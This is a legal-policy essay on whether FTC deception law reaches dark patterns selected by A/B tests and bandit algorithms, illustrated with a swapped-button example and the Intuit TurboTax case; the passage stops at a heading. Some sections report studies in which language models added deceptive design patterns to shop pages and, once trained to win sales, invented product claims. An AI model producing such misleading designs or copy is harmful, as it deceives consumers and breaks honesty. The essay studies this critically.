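# Effect or intent: how deception law should treat dark patterns selected by A/B testing and machine learning

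## What American deception law asks, and what changes when software picks the design

The main federal rule in the United States against misleading customers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. For most of its history, the rule concerned labels, advertisements and salesmen. It now also covers website and app interfaces, including dark patterns, which are designs that deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make.

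Many companies now choose their screens partly by showing different versions to different customers and keeping the one that brings in the most sign-ups or sales. Sometimes software both measures the results and picks the winner. A version can win because it is clearer or more appealing, or because it confuses people. If it wins by confusing people, but nobody at the company intended that or even noticed, has the company deceived its customers?

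The company may well have violated Section 5. The legal test is how the screen affects, or is likely to affect, the people who see it, which lawyers call an effect test. The older law of fraud uses an intent test, which depends on what the person responsible knew or meant, and under that test the same company would probably not be liable.

### The three elements of deception

Section 5 contains no general definition of "deceptive." The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, an October 1983 letter to the chairman of a House committee in which the FTC (1983) drew three elements from its decided cases. Two commissioners dissented from the statement.

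First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation can be express or implied. An omission counts when the seller leaves out something that customers needed to understand the rest correctly. Because the practice only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to produce a customer who was actually misled. Older decisions set the bar lower. In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), a case about inflated list prices for vacuum cleaners and floor polishers, the Third Circuit thought it enough that deception was possible.

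The FTC judges the whole impression, or, in a court's phrase that the Statement borrows, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." An old Listerine label printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The Commission found that, by placing the two together, the maker had told buyers that killing germs would prevent or cure colds. A true sentence elsewhere does not necessarily make an ad lawful. Readers may glance only at the headline, fine print may fail to correct it, and a seller who first reaches a customer through deception may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. On a web page, then, the size of a label and the order of the buttons are part of what the company has represented, along with the words.

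The Commission then considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the claim. In its standard example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but selling pastry made in Ohio under that name is not deceptive. A reading can be reasonable without being the only one or the most common one. A practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and if a seller targets a particular group, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

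Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as is information about matters such as safety or cost. In less obvious cases it may want evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey or the fact that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature. It treats materiality and injury as the same concept, because a deception injures consumers if they would have chosen differently without it.

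None of these elements requires the Commission to determine what the seller intended. Under the Statement, proof that a seller meant to make a claim is evidence that the claim was material.

### What fraud requires and Section 5 does not

The requirements for fraud are different. *False and Misleading Advertising* (Handler, 1929) set out what a buyer had to prove in an action of deceit, the common-law suit for fraud. The advertisement had to contain a false statement of fact, not opinion or sales talk. The advertiser had to know it was false, a requirement lawyers call scienter. The buyer also had to have relied on the statement in making the purchase and been harmed as a result.

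Handler's example is a woman in Massachusetts who swallowed part of a nail in a loaf of bread. The wrapper described the bread as "100 per cent pure." She lost on almost every point. The court took "pure" to be a claim about the ingredients, which were fine. She had no proof that the bakery knew about the nail. And she had ordered her groceries without naming a brand of bread, so she could not show that the wrapper had influenced her.

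| | Common-law fraud | Deception under Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller conveyed | A false statement of fact | A representation, omission or practice likely to mislead |
| The seller's state of mind | The seller knew the statement was false | No requirement |
| The audience | This buyer relied on the statement | Reasonable consumers would probably misunderstand |
| Importance | The statement induced the purchase | The claim is likely to affect choice or conduct |
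| Harm | The buyer proves a loss | Likely injury follows from materiality |
| Who brings the case | The buyer | The FTC |

Knowledge is the requirement that matters most for automated design, but it is not the only one to disappear. Individual reliance and proven loss go too, which makes sense when the plaintiff is an agency acting for the public at large. (Customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. State consumer-protection statutes, many of them similar, do let them sue.)

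In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, Dickinson (2024) stresses continuity from the medieval cases to the FTC Act: sellers have had to deal honestly, and buyers have had to look after their own interests. This seems right about buyers, as the Danish pastry example suggests, but less right about sellers. One of Dickinson's own cases, from 1491, concerns a merchant who sold a cask of malmsey "knowing the wine to be stale" while vouching that it was good. A fraud claim would depend on that knowledge, but under Section 5 the result would be the same without it. Dickinson (2026) states in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* that a design likely to mislead a reasonable consumer is unlawful even if it came about by accident.

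### Why legislators left out the state of mind

Congress had already tried a law that required proof of intent, and it worked badly. In 1912 it outlawed false claims about what medicines could cure, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to swindle people. According to FDA Consumer's *The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), a defendant could escape by showing that he believed in his fake remedy, and this remained a major weakness for 26 years. The magazine belonged to the agency that enforces the drug laws, so it isn't a neutral source, but people who worked on state advertising law had much the same trouble.

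The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* sponsored a model statute that made it a crime to publish an advertisement containing an untrue, deceptive or misleading statement of fact. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the advertiser knew the statement was false or that anyone had relied on it. Twenty-three states had adopted the statute by 1929. Twelve states substituted a version that punished only advertisers who knew their claims were false or would have known with reasonable care, a change the sponsors strenuously opposed. *Printers' Ink* complained that the word "knowingly" confused the issue, prolonged the argument and gave defendants material for appeals.

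Another argument concerned who should carry the risk. According to Handler, Harry Nims, who drafted the model statute, reasoned that the advertiser alone profits from the advertisement and is best placed to know whether it is true, and so owes the public reasonable precautions. The same reasoning applies easily to a company that experiments on its own screens, because the company earns the extra sales from the winning version and can inspect that version at any time.

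Honest mistakes mislead people just as well as lies do. *The Federal Trade Commission and Its Relation to Advertising* (Davis, 1940), a speech by the Commission's chairman, describes false advertisements that came from ignorance of the law, a sincere but wrong belief in the product, or an overly enthusiastic employee acting without the knowledge of the head of the firm. The Commission acted against these as well. It usually let the advertiser sign an agreement to stop, and most were glad to. The enthusiastic employee is probably the closest thing in the older material to an automated experiment, because in both cases a person or system in the firm, rewarded for results, puts out a misleading message that the people in charge have never seen.

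The mild consequences of a violation made it easier not to require intent. In *Regina*, the Third Circuit explained that proof of intent to deceive is unnecessary because the Act exists to protect the public, not to punish wrongdoers. When Congress wanted to punish, it did mention intent. The U.S. Congress' *An Act to amend the Act creating the Federal Trade Commission* (1938) added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5 without mentioning intent. The same statute made false advertising of food, drugs, devices and cosmetics a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison for a first offense, but only if the product might injure health or the advertiser acted "with intent to defraud or mislead."

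That is good evidence of what Congress did but only indirect evidence of why. The committee report on the original 1914 Act gives another reason for the open wording, which is that a list of every unfair practice would have been endless. *Regina* is also weaker authority on innocent sellers than its language suggests. The manufacturer knew that shops rarely charged its list prices, and the order covered only prices that the manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, were too high. So the court, relying on an earlier decision, stated the rule about intent without having to apply it to an innocent seller.

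### How software comes to pick a screen

An A/B test shows different versions of a screen, called variants, to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Variants are often scored by conversion rate, the share of users who take the action the business wants, such as signing up. Because chance decides who sees which variant, a difference in score too large to be luck must come from the design.

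Search engines mark paid results with a small label, "Sponsored." Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues point out in *Dark Patterns* that a test might show more people clicking on ads when the label is smaller. The click count includes both people who wanted the ad and people who mistook it for an ordinary result, so a team that watches only the count will conclude that the smaller label is the better design. Something like this may have happened at Google, which changed its labels so that ads were hard to tell from other results, then reversed the change after a backlash. Narayanan and colleagues presume that ad clicks had gone up, but they give no figures.

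Companies routinely run tests of this sort, even on very small details. Narayanan and colleagues quote Douglas Bowman, once a leading designer at Google, who complained in 2009 about a team that could not choose between two blues and was testing 41 shades between them. A large service may have dozens of tests running at the same time. Software can also run the tests. In Dickinson's 2024 account, a company can split its users into thousands of groups, and an algorithm can sort the users, assign the variants and even design them.

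One program suited to this is a bandit algorithm, which keeps testing variants while sending more and more users to those that score best. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits," because a gambler has to spend some coins finding out which machine pays best before spending the rest on it. Given several sizes of "Sponsored" label, the program might begin by showing each to an equal share of users. It then shifts users toward whichever size draws more clicks, but keeps a few on the others in case the pattern changes. In a plain A/B test, somebody normally reads the result at the end and decides what to do. A bandit algorithm may run indefinitely without anyone reading the results, so after a few weeks nearly everyone could be seeing the smallest label without any employee having chosen it.

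### Three ways to arrive at the same label

The small label can reach the public in three ways. In a designed trick, a designer shrinks it on purpose, hoping that people will mistake ads for results. In a knowingly kept variant, a team tries several sizes because it wants a tidier page, finds that the smallest wins, learns from interviews that users no longer realize they are looking at ads, and keeps that size anyway. In an unwatched selection, the bandit algorithm settles on the smallest label with no one watching.

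Fraud requires guilty knowledge, so a fraud claim depends heavily on how the design was chosen. Someone who designs a trick deliberately has that knowledge. A company that knowingly keeps a deceptive variant probably has it too, from the day of the interviews onward. When software selects the design and nobody is watching, a plaintiff cannot identify anyone who had it, because the engineers did not know which label would win and the program only counted clicks.

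How a company selects a design makes no difference to whether it is deceptive under Section 5, because users see the same label in each case. If the label leads a significant minority of reasonable users to take ads for ordinary results, and the difference is likely to affect what they click, the screen is deceptive. Dickinson reaches this conclusion about A/B tests in general in the 2026 paper, warning that a design may perform best because it confuses people. The older authorities did not involve a program that picks its own advertisements, so a company might argue that the choice was not really its own. That argument seems unlikely to succeed. The U.S. Congress empowered the Commission to stop corporations from "using" deceptive practices, and a company that puts a screen in front of its customers is using it, however the screen was chosen.

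### Deception and manipulation

Deception law covers only dark patterns that depend on a false belief, and plenty work without one. Dickinson describes "confirmshaming," where the button for turning down an offer reads something like "No thanks, I don't want to save money." The button embarrasses users without misleading them. Manipulation, in the sense of influence that distorts a choice, is therefore a wider category than deception. This difference is one reason to be careful with statistics about dark patterns. A 2020 study by Geronimo and colleagues found them in 95% of 240 popular apps, but, as Dickinson notes, it counted any interface that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user.

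The same screen can deceive some users and only wear down others. Instagram has repeatedly asked users to turn on notifications, with "Not Now" and "OK" as the only answers. A user who taps "OK" out of weariness has no false belief, but one who taps it after concluding that the app must require notifications does, and Dickinson calls the design a borderline case for that reason. Dickinson also treats buried cancellation buttons as deceptive, which fits some cases better than others, since a customer who knows that the button exists but cannot find it has no false belief.

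When a practice traps people without deceiving them, the FTC can turn to Section 5's ban on unfair practices. Under the test the FTC set out in a 1980 letter to two senators, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. One example in the letter is a furnace company whose servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy services or parts. The customers fully understood their situation, but the practice was unfair because it obstructed their free decision, as a screen design can also do.

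Unfairness does not depend on intent either. The Commission once listed immoral or unscrupulous conduct as a separate factor, but in its 1980 letter it reported that it had never rested a case on that factor alone and would not do so in future. Unfairness requires a substantial injury rather than a false belief. Trivial harms do not qualify, and emotional ones ordinarily do not, but a small harm to a large number of people can be enough. The test can therefore cover an algorithm that learns to hide the cancel button, because people lose money. It is less likely to cover one that learns to nag people into turning on notifications, since the harm is mostly annoyance.

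## The swapped buttons: how an experiment selects a misleading screen that nobody intended

In an example from Dickinson's 2026 paper, a company asks visitors to its website whether they want to join a marketing list, using a "yes" button and a "no" button. It then tries a version with the buttons swapped, and more people join. The extra sign-ups come from confused visitors who press where they expect "no" to be and enroll by accident.

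### What the experiment counts

Dickinson gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 12% of visitors want the mailing list. On the clear screen, everyone presses the button they mean to, so 12% join. On the swapped screen, 20% of visitors press the wrong button, whether or not they want the list.

| Out of 1,000 visitors | Clear screen | Swapped screen |
|---|---|---|
| Want the list and join | 120 | 96 |
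| Want the list but decline by mistake | 0 | 24 |
| Do not want the list but join by mistake | 0 | 176 |
| Do not want the list and decline | 880 | 704 |
| Sign-ups the company counts | 120 (12%) | 272 (27.2%) |

The company compares 27.2% with 12% and concludes that the swapped screen is more than twice as good. But the swapped screen signs up fewer of the people who wanted the newsletter, and it misleads one visitor in five. The share of visitors misled is what matters under Section 5, and the company never measured it. The sign-up count would be the same if the screen had honestly persuaded another 152 people in every 1,000 that the newsletter was worth having.

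Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help separate persuasion from confusion. It only helps rule out luck, which is already an implausible explanation. With 1,000 visitors on each screen, the gap is almost nine times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to luck). Dickinson instead recommends finding out why people clicked, for instance through interviews or eye tracking.

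The result also doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. Let *w* be the share of visitors who want the list and *e* the share who press the wrong button. The sign-up rate is *w* on the clear screen and *w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e* on the swapped screen. The swapped screen's gain is therefore *e*(1 − 2*w*), which is positive whenever fewer than half of visitors want the list. That is usually the case, because most people don't want most mailing lists or trial memberships. When most people mean "no," random mistakes turn more noes into yeses than the other way around. The error rate affects the size of the gain but not which screen wins. If only one visitor in a hundred slipped, the swapped screen would still win, with a sign-up rate of 12.76%.

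### When cancellations change the winner

The swapped screen can lose if the company counts only subscribers who stay. Suppose everyone who joined on purpose stays. Per 1,000 visitors, the swapped screen has 24 fewer of these subscribers than the clear one, so it loses only if fewer than 24 of its 176 accidental subscribers stay, which means more than about 86% of them cancel. If half of them cancel, the swapped screen finishes with 184 subscribers, compared with the clear screen's 120.

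The error rate doesn't affect this calculation either. The two screens tie when the share of accidental subscribers who stay is *w*/(1 − *w*), or 12/88 here. For an offer that 40% of visitors want, the clear screen wins once more than a third of the accidental subscribers cancel, but for an offer that only 5% want, about 95% must cancel. Cancellations are therefore the weakest check on the offers that the fewest visitors want.

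Timing weakens the check further, because the test may end before accidental subscribers cancel. They may not discover that they have joined until the first email arrives, and some will delete several emails before unsubscribing. Even a company that waits may struggle to detect the difference. If 90% of accidental subscribers cancel, the swapped screen ends up with 11.4% of visitors subscribed, against 12% for the other screen. The company would need roughly 40,000 visitors on each screen for an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, whereas about 100 on each would be enough to detect the initial jump in sign-ups.

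### Letting a program choose

A bandit algorithm can get to the same screen with nobody reading the results. One of the simplest versions, called epsilon-greedy, would work like this:

1. An engineer gives the program the two layouts and tells it to score each visit 1 for a sign-up and 0 for anything else.
2. The program shows each layout to 100 visitors. On average, 12 join from the clear screen and 27 from the swapped one.
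3. It sends nine of every ten new visitors to the layout with the higher average score, and for the tenth it picks a layout at random.
4. After each visit it updates the averages and returns to step 3.

If the clear layout leads at first by luck, the random picks keep adding data about the swapped layout until its average is higher. The swapped layout then gets 95% of the traffic, so about 9,500 of the next 10,000 visitors see it. It misleads 1,900 of them, and 1,672 end up on a list they did not want.

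Someone supplied the layouts, chose sign-ups as the score and left the program running, but nobody decided to mislead anyone. In a more automated system, nobody has to think of swapping the buttons, because the software can generate layouts by combining settings for order, size and color. The engineer could make the program score subscribers who are still on the list after a month, but the result of each visit would then take a month to arrive. That delay is a strong practical reason to score clicks and sign-ups instead.

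### Other accidents

Dickinson lists five kinds of dark pattern that are easy to create by accident. One is confusing wording, which includes the swapped buttons and double negatives such as "Do you not wish to opt out?" Nagging reminders and buried cancel buttons are two more, and both can come from a team's targets for raising opt-ins or reducing cancellations. The fourth kind is preselected boxes and oversensitive "buy now" buttons, which are meant to speed up checkout but can lead to unintended purchases. The fifth is an outdated claim about privacy or security, which can occur without any experiment when a company changes its software and forgets to update the description.

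These explanations are plausible, but Dickinson doesn't trace a real screen from its test to its launch, so they are little evidence of how common such accidents are. Many dark patterns are certainly deliberate. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) examined about 11,000 shopping websites and found 22 outside companies that supplied dark patterns ready-made. One had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders. A plugin for online shops was advertised as a way to "create fake orders of the selected products" and display them as if real customers had placed them, and a shop that enters invented sales into such a tool can hardly attribute the deception to an algorithm.

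### Is deception inevitable?

The legal scholar Lauren Willis makes a stronger claim than Dickinson, arguing in *Deception by Design* (2020) that where deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms that optimize only for profit "will inevitably engage in deception." On this account, machine-learning systems can learn to deceive people even though nobody designed them to. Willis also proposes changing how courts handle such cases, but the prediction can be judged separately from the remedies.

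The claim follows almost directly from its conditions. If a deceptive screen earns the most, and a program reliably finds whichever screen earns the most, the program will find the deceptive one. It is harder to say how often those conditions hold. The deceptive screen has to earn more than the best honest alternative, not just make a profit. It also has to be among the screens the program tries. And the program has to measure profit, whereas many measure clicks.

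A small change in the refund rate can decide whether the first condition is met. Suppose the swapped buttons sell a paid membership. A willing member is worth $40 to the company over time, and an accidental one pays a single $10 charge before noticing. Per 1,000 visitors, the clear screen earns $4,800. The swapped screen earns $3,840 from willing members, plus any charges it keeps from the 176 accidental ones. If half of them get refunds, its total is $4,720 and the clear screen wins. If only 40% do, its total is $4,896 and the swapped screen wins. Complaints, disputed card charges and lost repeat purchases would all reduce the swapped screen's earnings further. A grocer that depends on weekly orders should therefore have much less to gain from the swap than a company selling something people buy once.

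These pressures work only if customers notice and react, and Willis gives reasons to doubt that they reliably do. Consumers under-report deception, and the fine print in their contracts often blocks them from suing. Enforcement agencies lack resources and impose penalties too small to deter deception. A single competitor rarely has enough at stake to bring a case.

Reputation has another weakness as a check on experiments. An A/B test compares two groups, but an angry customer who saw the swapped screen may warn friends who would have seen the clear one. The lost sales then lower both screens' scores, so comparing the scores doesn't reveal the loss. A program set to maximize profit maximizes only the profit it can attribute to each screen. Willis's prediction can therefore come true even where deception loses money overall.

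Some experimental evidence suggests that mild tricks can increase sign-ups, at least in the short run. Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*, a chapter on a website that documents such designs, describes a survey experiment with 1,963 participants. In the mild version, people who did not immediately accept an offer of data protection had to choose "Other options" and then refuse on another screen or two. People shown this version were more than twice as likely to sign up as people shown a plain choice. The aggressive version added more steps and a countdown timer that kept people from clicking through quickly.

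According to Dickinson, aggressive dark patterns have provoked a strong consumer backlash. That leaves mild ones as the main difficulty for anyone relying on reputation to deter companies. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, which reports the experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz find an especially strong case for legal action against mild dark patterns. They also presume that dark patterns are spreading because companies' secret A/B tests have shown them to be the most profitable choice. That seems likely for some companies, but the tests are secret, so it remains a presumption.

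### Who gets the confusing screen

So far every visitor has had the same chance of seeing each screen, but software can also choose a screen for each visitor. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Harm* that the effect depends on the customer. Algorithms are likely to help well-informed people without behavioral biases by bringing them what they want. People who lack information are easier to talk into foolish choices, and biases such as unrealistic optimism or a focus on the short term expose people to serious harm.

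Similarly, suppose the program testing the swapped buttons can identify a group in which 70% want the mailing list. The clear screen signs up 70% of them and the swapped screen only 62%, because most of the mistakes turn a yes into a no. Since the program picks whichever screen gets more sign-ups, it shows this group the clear screen and misleads groups that mostly don't want the list by showing them the swapped one.

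Personalization can also remove the protection that attentive customers' cancellations give to everyone else. Suppose there are two equally large groups, again with 12% wanting the list and 20% pressing the wrong button. Among accidental subscribers, 95% cancel in the attentive group and 79% in the less attentive group. The average is 87%, so if everyone must see the same screen, the clear one keeps slightly more subscribers. But a program that can tell the groups apart will show the swapped screen to the less attentive group, where it keeps 13.3% of visitors as subscribers instead of 12%.

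This doesn't make personalization bad in general. Bar-Gill (2026), writing with Sunstein in reply to comments on the book, stresses that personalization also brings many of the benefits of algorithms and that forbidding it would have drawbacks. The reply repeats the book's concern that "unsophisticated consumers" are especially vulnerable. In the example, the people who get the worse screen are the ones who don't check their email carefully.

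### Where the misleading versions come from

An experiment can pick a deceptive screen only if one is among the options. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could increasingly be what puts it there, because companies now use these models to write the code for web pages.

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build part of a fictitious online shop with ChatGPT, either a product overview or a checkout. The participants then used neutral business language to request changes, such as "increase the likelihood of us selling our product." All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive pattern, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT gave no warnings. The participants wanted sales, and most were satisfied with the outcome and saw no moral problem with it. Only four expressed concern.

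In a larger study, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the business goal matters. They had four language models generate 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as shopping carts, deal banners and cancellation pages, and designers checked each one for deceptive patterns. When the instructions stated no goal, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive pattern. The share rose to 68.3% when the instructions listed business goals such as maximizing sales and conversion rate. It was 46.7% when they emphasized usability, but the difference from 52.5% was not statistically significant.

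The increase is more informative than the level, because Chen and colleagues used a very broad definition. The most common problem they describe in detail, with 226 instances, was using color to encourage an action, such as a bright red button on a deal banner. Few courts would call that deceptive. Other findings are more relevant to deception law, including high product ratings shown without the number of reviewers, and carts that did not let shoppers remove an item. Also, no customers took part, and the designers relied partly on the models' explanations of their own choices, which a customer would never see.

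Neither study selected designs by their results. The models presumably picked up these patterns from websites in their training data, so this is a different cause of accidental deception from the one behind the swapped buttons. The two could easily combine. A company might ask a model for twenty checkout pages that will raise sales, get several misleading ones without asking for them, and let a bandit algorithm send customers to whichever sells the most.

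### Training a model to sell

The closest thing to a direct test of Willis's prediction is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small language models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to win sales. Each model wrote pairs of pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, working from 1,024 product descriptions. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. The trained models then wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and a separate model checked these against the product descriptions for misrepresentation.

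| Model and training method | Contests won against the original model | Misleading pitches, original model | Misleading pitches, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in every row, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training on pitches and comments, the model's pitch advertised "soft and flexible silicone material," which was not in the product description either. Training had rewarded the model only for being chosen, not for inventing facts.

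The paper's summary states the result more dramatically, as a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods. The "sales" are wins in head-to-head contests, and the 14.0% is the rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Even that small rise is uncertain, because the original and trained models had identical scores in two of El and Zou's three runs of the misrepresentation check. Qwen fits the theory poorly in another way, because it became more misleading while winning almost no extra contests.

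Better evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of personalities. After training on pitches and comments, Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher in all three runs of the check. As in the original experiment, misrepresentation rose on average for both models and both training methods. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly solid, though its size is small and varies a good deal.

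The same study also shows that optimizing for an audience doesn't inevitably make a model less accurate, and can make it more accurate. El and Zou trained the models to write social media posts about news stories, again rewarding whatever the simulated audience preferred. Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. Llama's result is consistent with Willis's condition, since this audience may not have rewarded deception in its posts.

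El and Zou checked part of the result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to human ones. El and Zou did not test whether the false claims caused the preference, or whether anyone believed them. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't spend any money.

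Misleading copy could be more or less of a problem in a live shop than in the simulation. A shop's customers compare rival products and prices, not two pitches for the same item, and its lawyers may read the copy before it goes out. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the problem. But a shop can run its experiment on millions of visitors for years, so it could find misleading phrases that a single round of training would miss. The simulated customers never received the watch case. A real buyer could see what it was made of, return it and leave a bad review, but the score used to train the models included none of that.

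## The TurboTax case: how many consumers must be misled, and is deception a kind of fraud?

In the swapped-button example, one visitor in five pressed the wrong button. The 1983 Statement gives no number for how many people must be misled, only the phrase "significant minority." In the FTC's case against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, the two sides argued at length over how to measure a significant minority. The case then went to a federal appeals court, which compared deception with fraud. Fraud depends on guilty knowledge, so that comparison could matter a great deal to a company whose software picked the misleading screen.

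### Free for one taxpayer in three

TurboTax Free Edition costs nothing, but Intuit limits it to people with what it calls "simple tax returns." Only about a third of American taxpayers qualify, according to Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya in the FTC's opinion, *In the Matter of Intuit Inc* (2024). A mortgage deduction, rental income or a charitable donation over $300 was enough to disqualify someone. The definition also changed from year to year. People with unemployment income could use the free product for their 2020 taxes but not their 2021 taxes.

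In one TurboTax campaign, the people at a cattle auction, a spelling bee and an exercise class said almost nothing except the word "free." In a commercial for the 2015 Super Bowl, British soldiers headed off the Boston Tea Party by offering free tax filing. Small white print limited the offer to simple returns, and it appeared for about three seconds at the end. Intuit's own expert calculated that a tenth of the company's "free" advertising did not mention simple returns.

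The FTC issued an administrative complaint against Intuit in March 2022. Its administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, ruled against the company in August 2023, finding that the ads were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. The Commission unanimously agreed in January 2024. According to PBS's *TurboTax maker Intuit barred from advertising 'free' tax services* (2024), the order barred the company from calling a service free unless it was free for everyone or the ads clearly disclosed who was eligible. Intuit appealed immediately, noting that the order carried no monetary penalty.

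Much of the case concerned the meaning of "simple." Intuit argued that its disclosure was accurate and that the government and rival companies used the same term. Bedoya replied that ordinary people don't define "simple" by tax form. One customer thought a return was very simple because it reported less than $15,000 in income. A disclosure that is true under the company's definition doesn't help if many readers use a different one.

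Intuit also pointed out that customers had to visit its website, where they could read the full conditions. But the homepage repeated the "free" claims in large type and put the conditions behind a small link. Most new users (53%) reached the product comparison page only after creating an account. The Commission held that a misleading first contact breaks the law online just as it does in a shop.

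People wrote these ads, so the deception was not accidental in the way it was with the swapped buttons. Intuit added the word "guaranteed" specifically to overcome skepticism about free offers. But Bedoya used the company's documents mainly to show how strongly the word "free" affects people. The finding of deception did not depend on whether anyone at Intuit wanted ineligible people to believe they qualified.

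### A survey of people who could not file for free

The FTC's lawyers hired Nathan Novemsky, a professor of consumer psychology and marketing at Yale. In March 2022 he surveyed 607 people who had not yet filed their taxes and did not qualify for Free Edition. He asked whether they thought they could file for free with TurboTax and whether they thought they had a "simple U.S. return."

| Mistaken belief | Had not used TurboTax in three years | Had paid for TurboTax in that time |
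|---|---|---|
| "I can file for free with TurboTax" | 52.7% | 24.1% |
| "I have a simple U.S. return" | 55% | 28.6% |

The 52.7% and 24.1% figures are shares of ineligible people only. If two-thirds of taxpayers are ineligible, they equal about 35% and 16% of all taxpayers. Intuit preferred to count only people who file online and said about half of them qualified, which would lower the figures to about 26% and 12%.

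Intuit argued in its appeal brief that Chappell was wrong to rely on the survey. Novemsky had not shown anyone an ad, and he had no control group, so he could not tell how much the survey itself had influenced the answers. Intuit also objected that the questions invited guessing, that earlier questions hinted at the answer, and that the sample was unrepresentative.

Bedoya had reasonable answers to several of these points. Novemsky had told participants not to guess and let them answer that they were unsure or lacked enough information. Intuit put the response rate below 5%, but that figure included people outside the target population. Among those who qualified for the survey, 78% completed it. Intuit's expert John Hauser had compared people's multiple-choice answers with their written ones and thrown out those he considered inconsistent. Even by his count, 22.5% of the people who had not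 recently used TurboTax wrongly believed they could file for free. Novemsky's corrected version of Hauser's analysis put the figure at 46%.

The missing control group is harder to dismiss. The survey is good evidence that many ineligible people held a false belief, but weaker evidence that the ads caused it. Someone who uses free email and maps might assume that basic tax software is free too. About 73% of the mistaken participants named TurboTax's ads, its website or both as a source of their belief, but people are not always right about where their beliefs come from. Chappell gave little weight to this part of Novemsky's analysis. The Commission gave it more, partly because TurboTax's "free" television ads were viewed more than 19 billion times in about four years, or almost 120 times per taxpayer. With that much advertising, it might have been impossible to find a control group that hadn't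 seen any.

Intuit's own estimate of how many customers it had deceived was far less convincing. Its expert Bruce Deal started with 55.5 million people who had logged in or opened an account in one tax season. He removed every group whose behavior he thought inconsistent with deception, including 17.6 million people who had left without starting a return or had abandoned one, until only 510 people remained. But people who had seen an ad promising free filing might have left because they discovered the price. Like a count of sign-ups, Deal's figure didn't measure what customers believed.

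### What a control group subtracts

In a copy test, researchers ask people what they believe after seeing an ad or screen. In a controlled copy test, they randomly assign some participants to see something without the disputed claim. Both groups should then contain similar shares of people who guess and people who already held the belief, so the difference between their results is the effect of the claim.

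Intuit had run a test like this on four ads for the 2020 tax year, and Bedoya used it against the company. Participants said whether they agreed that TurboTax allowed them to file their taxes for free.

| What participants saw | Agreed | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | about 33% | |
| Ad with small-print disclosure | 48% | 15 points |
| First ad without disclosure | 45% | 12 points |
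| Second ad without disclosure | 45% | 12 points |
| Third ad without disclosure | 57% | 24 points |

Suppose that of the 33 people in every 100 who agreed in the control group, 10 were guessing and 23 already believed it. Among 100 people who saw one of the weaker ads, we would expect about 33 to agree for the same reasons, plus 12 whom the ad persuaded. Subtracting 33 from 45 leaves those 12. The subtraction works without knowing how the 33 divide between guessers and believers, because random assignment makes their total about equal in both groups.

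Some of the 12 may have been right, though, because the test did not establish who could file for free. If a third of viewers qualified and the ads persuaded everyone equally, this ad newly misled about 8 viewers in 100, and the strongest ad would have misled about 16. On this evidence alone, the weaker ads might have been a fairly close case.

The true effect was probably larger, because people in the control group had presumably already seen TurboTax commercials. Some of their 33% may have come from Intuit's earlier advertising, and subtracting that 33% leaves only the effect of one more viewing. A control group is therefore most informative for something new, such as a recently launched screen, and understates the effect of a message the public has heard for years.

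A badly chosen control can also hide an effect. Hauser invented a brand called "Vertax" and showed one group a "free" ad with Intuit's original disclosures and another group a different ad with more prominent disclosures. The two groups were about equally likely to say they would start a return with Vertax, and Intuit took this as proof that the original disclosures had not deceived anyone. But both versions limited the offer to "simple" returns, so they may have misled people equally. The ads also differed in their jokes and settings, which could have canceled out any benefit from the better disclosures. Hauser did not ask whether people thought they could file for free.

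### How small a minority can be

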